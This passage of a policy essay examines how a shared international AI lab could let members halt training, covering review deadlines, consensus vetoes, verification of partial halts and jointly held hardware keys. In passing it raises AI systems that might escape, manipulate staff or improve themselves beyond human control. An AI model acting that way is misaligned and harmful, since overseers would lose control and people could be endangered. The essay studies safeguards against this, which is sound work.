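
The harm from stopping work is just as disputed, because it includes ground lost to outsiders. According to the Center for American Progress, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government that believes this will want reviewers who are strict about halts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence would exceed the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. It finds that the room for a moratorium currently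 appears limited but may be growing. A government that already puts the danger first will prefer lenient reviewers.

The arithmetic probably makes review look worse than it is. It assumes that the share of pretextual halts stays the same whatever the rules are, but members would probably invent more pretexts if every halt stood. It also assumes that reviewers must either uphold a halt or end it completely, but they could narrow it, for example by allowing training to resume without internet access. Much of the protection would then remain even if they had misjudged the member's motive.

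### Would one member's caution bind everyone?

In a shared lab, the most cautious member would set the risk limit for everyone. If it declared that it accepted no risk, paragraph 6 would let it stop almost anything.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips that would enforce agreed rules on their users. It considers whether a veto for every approving state might be desirable, and suggests that development which could endanger all of humanity should perhaps require the consent of all major stakeholders. But it also predicts that major states would reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

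Experience with consensus rules supports that concern. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the Arrangement's export-control lists.

One answer is to limit how long a member's own level of protection applies, for example to the first 90 days of a halt. After that, a level that all members had adopted in advance would apply. A member that found the common level too lax could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that caps training compute, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build.

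This answer is incomplete because leaving an AI project would not protect a country from a global catastrophe caused by that project. The SPS rules let each country choose its own level of protection, which works in trade because a country that bans a risky food is largely safe from it. For the gravest AI risks, members would have to negotiate a common level, and the SPS rules offer little help with that.

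### Can slow rulings keep up with fast training?

Delay usually favours the government whose measure is in force, and the WTO disputes took a median of 37 months. Under paragraph 3, a provisional halt ends after 90 days unless reviewers extend it, so the halting member has a reason to want a quick decision. Its partners would gain from delay instead, so the 90 days should stop running whenever a partner withholds data or access that the tests require.

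Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the time to prepare for faster work, and that the date gives interested parties a chance to influence the decision on renewal. Companies may also try to meet the conditions for lifting a limit while ignoring what those conditions are for, and others may try to keep the limit after the danger has passed. Members can reduce both problems by choosing the tests when the halt begins, before either side knows the results. They would have few precedents, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

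Fixed deadlines would not speed up the science. If a test takes a year, reviewers would have to either extend the halt repeatedly or end it without an answer.

### Would a demand for proof silence honest members?

Paragraph 1 requires only a reasonable belief because a member that expects to lose the case may keep an honest concern to itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses a similar choice for whistleblowers in a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but such a danger may be hard to prove for AI. One proposal would instead protect people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

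Even with a low bar at the start, some deterrent remains, because the member must describe a specific pathway three days later. A large country with its own evaluators could do this easily, but a small one might not have the staff. The lab's safety team should therefore have to help any member that asks, even if the team thinks the halt is mistaken. Members that lose a case should not be penalized, since many of them will have been honest.

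Deterring some halts is useful. A member that still cannot name a harm or suggest a test after three days of help is probably reacting to a general fear of AI, which the project's founders knew about when they joined.

### Can anyone verify a narrower halt?

A complete halt is easy to check because the chips are idle, but a partial halt is harder because someone has to confirm that the chips are doing only permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines countries agreeing to restrict the size of new training runs or stop them altogether, and says they would need to verify that both sides complied. On this argument, a member that does not trust its partners to respect a partial halt could reasonably insist on a full one.

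Unlike rival states, members of a shared lab can have their own staff work there and read the logs. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement suggests that partners who want a narrower safeguard than a halt should have to demonstrate that it works and let the halting member inspect it. A safeguard that nobody could check would not count as available.

Checking comparable work at home is much harder. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a convention that had no formal inspections, until defectors exposed the programme. Members would probably need inspectors in one another's national data centres to enforce either the consistency rule or the proposed ceiling.

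In Gan's model, such monitoring becomes more demanding the longer a halt lasts, because compute keeps growing while two countries pause, and a country that cheats later can reach the frontier faster. In Gan's example, a voluntary pause is sustainable for 18.9 months, after which deterring a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth. The limit rises to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but the pause is unsustainable from the start if it costs twice as much. A ceiling on national programmes would therefore be more credible in a halt of a few months than in one of several years.

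### What if a member ignores the ruling?

Governments sometimes abandon security agreements for unrelated reasons. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but compliance became harder to verify.

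In a shared lab, compliance would depend partly on who controlled the machines. A member that hosted the data centre could keep the power off even if the reviewers ruled against the halt. Finke mentions proposals for states to hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure jointly, so that each could stop the work by withholding its key. A member could then easily begin a halt, but it could also easily ignore a ruling against it. The founders could prevent this by designing the keys so that withholding one had no effect once the reviewers had ruled against the halt.

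A host government could still seize the hardware, but it would have to break the agreement openly and could no longer claim that the clause permitted the halt. WTO rulings have had a similar effect even where the market stayed closed.

### Halt first or review first?

The founders could require reviewers to approve a halt before it takes effect. This would stop Sudria from gaining a valuable month while its weak case was under review. But it would also let Norland's partners keep training a model that might be about to escape.

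The earlier figures allow a rough comparison if we assume that a first review takes ten days. If all 100 halts take effect at once, the lab loses 1,000 days of work during the reviews, 200 of them to pretexts. If halts must wait for approval, the lab loses no work during the reviews, but it runs systems for a total of 800 days after a member has sincerely warned that they are dangerous. Halting first is better if running such a system for a day is worse than losing 1.25 days of work. That is almost certainly true of a system that could escape or help someone carry out an attack, but prior review might be better for a danger that would build up slowly.

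For the hypothetical US project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends halting first and reviewing the decision afterwards. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a single contact person, who would not interact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official several hours later. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

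Hastings-Woodhouse also considers the danger that insiders might sabotage the project in the name of safety, and expects the need for senior approval after an hour to limit this. An alternative would be to let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk teams would review quickly. But some researchers think an AI system could improve itself beyond human control within hours or even minutes, and nobody can rule this out in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore regards letting all staff pause work immediately as the most cautious option.

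The comparison with a shared lab is imperfect because a state has more to gain from a false alarm than an employee does, and its partners cannot dismiss it. The states would also have no common superior to approve a longer halt. If the members voted on extensions and had to be unanimous, one impatient partner could end an honest halt. Requiring unanimity to end the halt would instead let the member that called it continue it forever. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a similar problem because it gives each member of its Executive Council a veto over its technical body's decisions.

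Independent reviewers avoid both vetoes if they act quickly. Within ten days, they could make a first check only of whether the member had described a specific pathway, proposed relevant tests and stopped comparable work at home. Norland would pass this check without having to prove that its model was dangerous, but Sudria would fail. The requirements would then become stricter the longer the halt lasted. Members could still get round the time limits by calling one short halt after another, so a member that had lost a review should need new evidence to stop the same system again.
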